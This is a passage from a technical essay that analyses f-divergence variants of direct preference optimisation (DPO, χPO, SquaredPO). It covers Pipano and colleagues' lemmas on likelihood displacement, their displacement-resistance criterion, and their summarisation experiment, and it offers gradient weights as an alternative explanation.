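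Their best-known claim is that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the RLHF optimum makes each preferred response more likely than the rejected one. This needs a qualification, because the reparameterisation can hold even when the optimum does not rank responses by reward. In the running example with β = 2.5, the reverse KL optimum is about (0.359, 0.321, 0.320), so y₁ is more likely than y₂ despite its lower reward. Yet β(log u₂ − log u₁) still equals the reward difference of exactly 1, and with full preference data the DPO loss is lowest at this policy. A large β or a poor reference policy can prevent the penalised optimum from ranking responses by reward.

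### Penalising only the responses in the data

Pipano and colleagues describe the coverage problem in another way. For one prompt, let S be the set of responses that appear in the data, and penalise only those:

maximise Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ_{y in S} π_ref(y) f(u(y)).

The first sum still runs over all responses. Their Lemma 1 states that, for any DPO-inducing f, this problem leads to the same f-DPO loss as the original. The earlier derivation still applies because every response in S keeps some probability and has the same marginal value, λ. Asadi and colleagues had already proved this for reverse KL.

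The restricted problem has very different solutions. When f is convex and f' is invertible, the solution depends on what the probabilities inside S add up to when λ equals the highest reward outside S. If the sum is less than one, the optimal policy uses this λ and gives all the remaining probability to the best unseen response. If the sum is one or more, no unseen response gets any probability.

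In the running example with β = 1, let S contain y₁ and y₂. With the generator u log u, the optimum is (0.025, 0.041, 0.935) for the restricted problem and (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) for the full penalty. The reward gap between y₁ and y₂ is 1 in both cases, so both policies have the same DPO loss on comparisons of y₁ and y₂.

Lemma 2 concerns how far the compared responses fall. It assumes that f is DPO-inducing and has a unique global minimum at some c between 0 and 1 (c may equal 1), and that some unseen response has at least as high a reward as the compared response y. Any optimum of the restricted problem then satisfies

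π(y) ≤ c π_ref(y).

To see why, suppose that y has a ratio above c. Lowering the ratio to c and giving the freed probability to the best unseen response reduces the penalty on y without reducing the expected reward. The unseen response carries no penalty, so the original policy was not optimal. The assumption about rewards is mild when S contains two responses out of an enormous number.

The minimum of u log u is at 1/e, about 0.368, so the preferred and rejected responses each lose at least 63% of their probability. This resembles likelihood displacement, so Pipano and colleagues call a generator displacement-resistant if its minimum is at 1 or above. They list minima at 0.368 for DPO, 0.567 for χPO and 1 for SquaredPO, and expect displacement to become less severe in that order. They prove that the condition is necessary in their setting, but not that it is sufficient.

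### The minimum can be moved without changing the loss

This criterion depends on the location of f's minimum, which the loss does not determine. As noted at the start, adding k(u − 1) to f, for any constant k, leaves the divergence and all differences of f' unchanged. The f-DPO loss and the trained model therefore stay the same, even though the minimum moves.

| Generator | Location of minimum | Optimum when only y₁ and y₂ are in the penalty | Optimum with the full penalty |
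|---|---|---|---|
| u log u + (u − 1) | 0.135 | (0.009, 0.015, 0.976) | (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) |
| u log u | 0.368 | (0.025, 0.041, 0.935) | (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) |
| u log u − (u − 1) | 1 | (0.068, 0.110, 0.822) | (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) |

All three rows correspond to ordinary DPO. Zhang also uses the last generator, u log u − u + 1, calling it unnormalised KL and noting that it equals KL when both policies sum to one. By Pipano and colleagues' criterion, DPO is displacement-resistant with this generator but not with u log u.

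The restricted problem changes because the added term no longer sums to zero. Over S alone, it adds a penalty of βk for each unit of probability that the policy places on the compared responses. A positive k therefore favors moving probability off those responses, and a negative k favors keeping it there. The restricted problem depends on k, which the original problem does not determine.

For any strictly convex f, subtracting f'(1)(u − 1) puts the minimum at 1. This is the f'(1) = 0 convention mentioned at the start, and under it DPO and χPO both meet the criterion. SquaredPO can also fail it, because its loss follows equally well from ½(log u)² + (u − 1), whose minimum is at 0.567, the same point as the minimum of χPO's published generator.

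Both lemmas remain correct, but they describe particular restricted problems. Each loss corresponds to many such problems, with different caps on the compared responses, so we cannot use the criterion to rank losses. Any practical difference between DPO, χPO and SquaredPO must come from something that does not depend on k.

### The SquaredPO experiment

Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the TL;DR summarisation data for four epochs, with β = 0.01 for every loss. A GPT-4 model compared each trained model's summaries with those of the starting model on 512 validation posts.

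| Epochs | SquaredPO win rate | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8 ± 0.7% | 51.2 ± 0.8% | 51.8 ± 1.0% |
| 2 | 50.6 ± 1.1% | 48.9 ± 1.1% | 45.0 ± 1.1% |
| 4 | 51.0 ± 0.7% | 48.3 ± 1.1% | 34.7 ± 1.3% |

Longer training badly degrades DPO but not SquaredPO. However, SquaredPO never scores much above 50%, which is what an unchanged model would score. DPO after one epoch has the best result in the table, but its lead is within the margin of error. The experiment is good evidence that SquaredPO avoids damage, but weak evidence that it teaches the model anything about summarising. After one epoch, the three methods scored almost the same on two general benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench.

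Preferred responses lost probability under both DPO and SquaredPO, an effect called displacement, but they lost much less under SquaredPO. Pipano and colleagues then tracked the preferred responses whose probability fell in the first epoch. Under DPO, 99.63% of them kept losing probability in each of the next three epochs, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. In a second test, with Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct and the UltraFeedback data, the figures were 35.57% for DPO and 1.64% for SquaredPO.

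In the main experiment with SquaredPO, only 10.91% of the responses that lost probability in the first epoch fell again in the second, so most regained some of it. Random fluctuation around a stable level would not produce this result, because if each response were equally likely to rise or fall in each epoch, 50% would fall again.

The evidence has limits. All the runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO choices for the learning rate and β and did not tune them for SquaredPO. The win rates come from one model and one data set, and there are no displacement figures for χPO.

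### Gradient weights as an explanation

The gradient weight u f''(u) is a better candidate explanation because it does not depend on k. The important quantity is how far the log-ratios must move to bring the loss near zero. The table uses the experiment's β of 0.01 and a margin of 4.6, which gives a loss of 0.01 per pair. Each column covers one response, with the other held at its reference probability.

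| Loss | Log-ratio if only the rejected response moves | Log-ratio if only the preferred response moves |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −460 | 460 |
| χPO | −459 | 6.1 |
| SquaredPO | −4.6 | impossible, the margin stays below 0.004 |
| Forward KL | −6.1 | impossible, the margin stays below 0.01 |

A short summary will not reach a log-ratio of −460 in any normal training run, so at this β the DPO loss never gets close to its minimum. When the rejected response's log-ratio is −50, the gradient coefficient is still about three quarters of its starting value, so training keeps pushing the response's probability down.

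In SquaredPO, the coefficient on the rejected response (omitting the common factor β) starts at 0.5, as in DPO, but then rises to about 28 at a log-ratio of −3. It falls back to about 0.5 at −5 and is below one ten-millionth at −6, where the loss has almost stopped pushing the response down.

When the preferred response's ratio is below 1, neither loss pushes its probability down directly. The probability falls mainly because the two responses share the network's parameters, so an update that lowers the rejected response can also lower the preferred one. A loss that stops pushing the rejected response down therefore also stops lowering the preferred one. If the preferred response has fallen further than the rejected one, SquaredPO also gives it the larger weight and pushes it back up. Pipano and colleagues attribute this effect to a rising effective β.

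The weights explain χPO's results less well. Since χPO behaves like DPO at low ratios, it should lower the probability of preferred responses about as much. But it can satisfy the loss by raising that probability moderately, which may be why its win rate held up better. Testing this would require the missing displacement figures.

Two further runs would help decide between the explanations. If the weights are responsible, forward KL at the same β should limit displacement about as well as SquaredPO, because it stops at a similar log-ratio. DPO with β = 1 should also limit displacement, since it reaches the same margin at a log-ratio of −4.6. If DPO with a larger β matched SquaredPO on both displacement and win rate, SquaredPO's advantage in this experiment would come mostly from a stronger effective penalty, which developers can get by raising β without changing the divergence.
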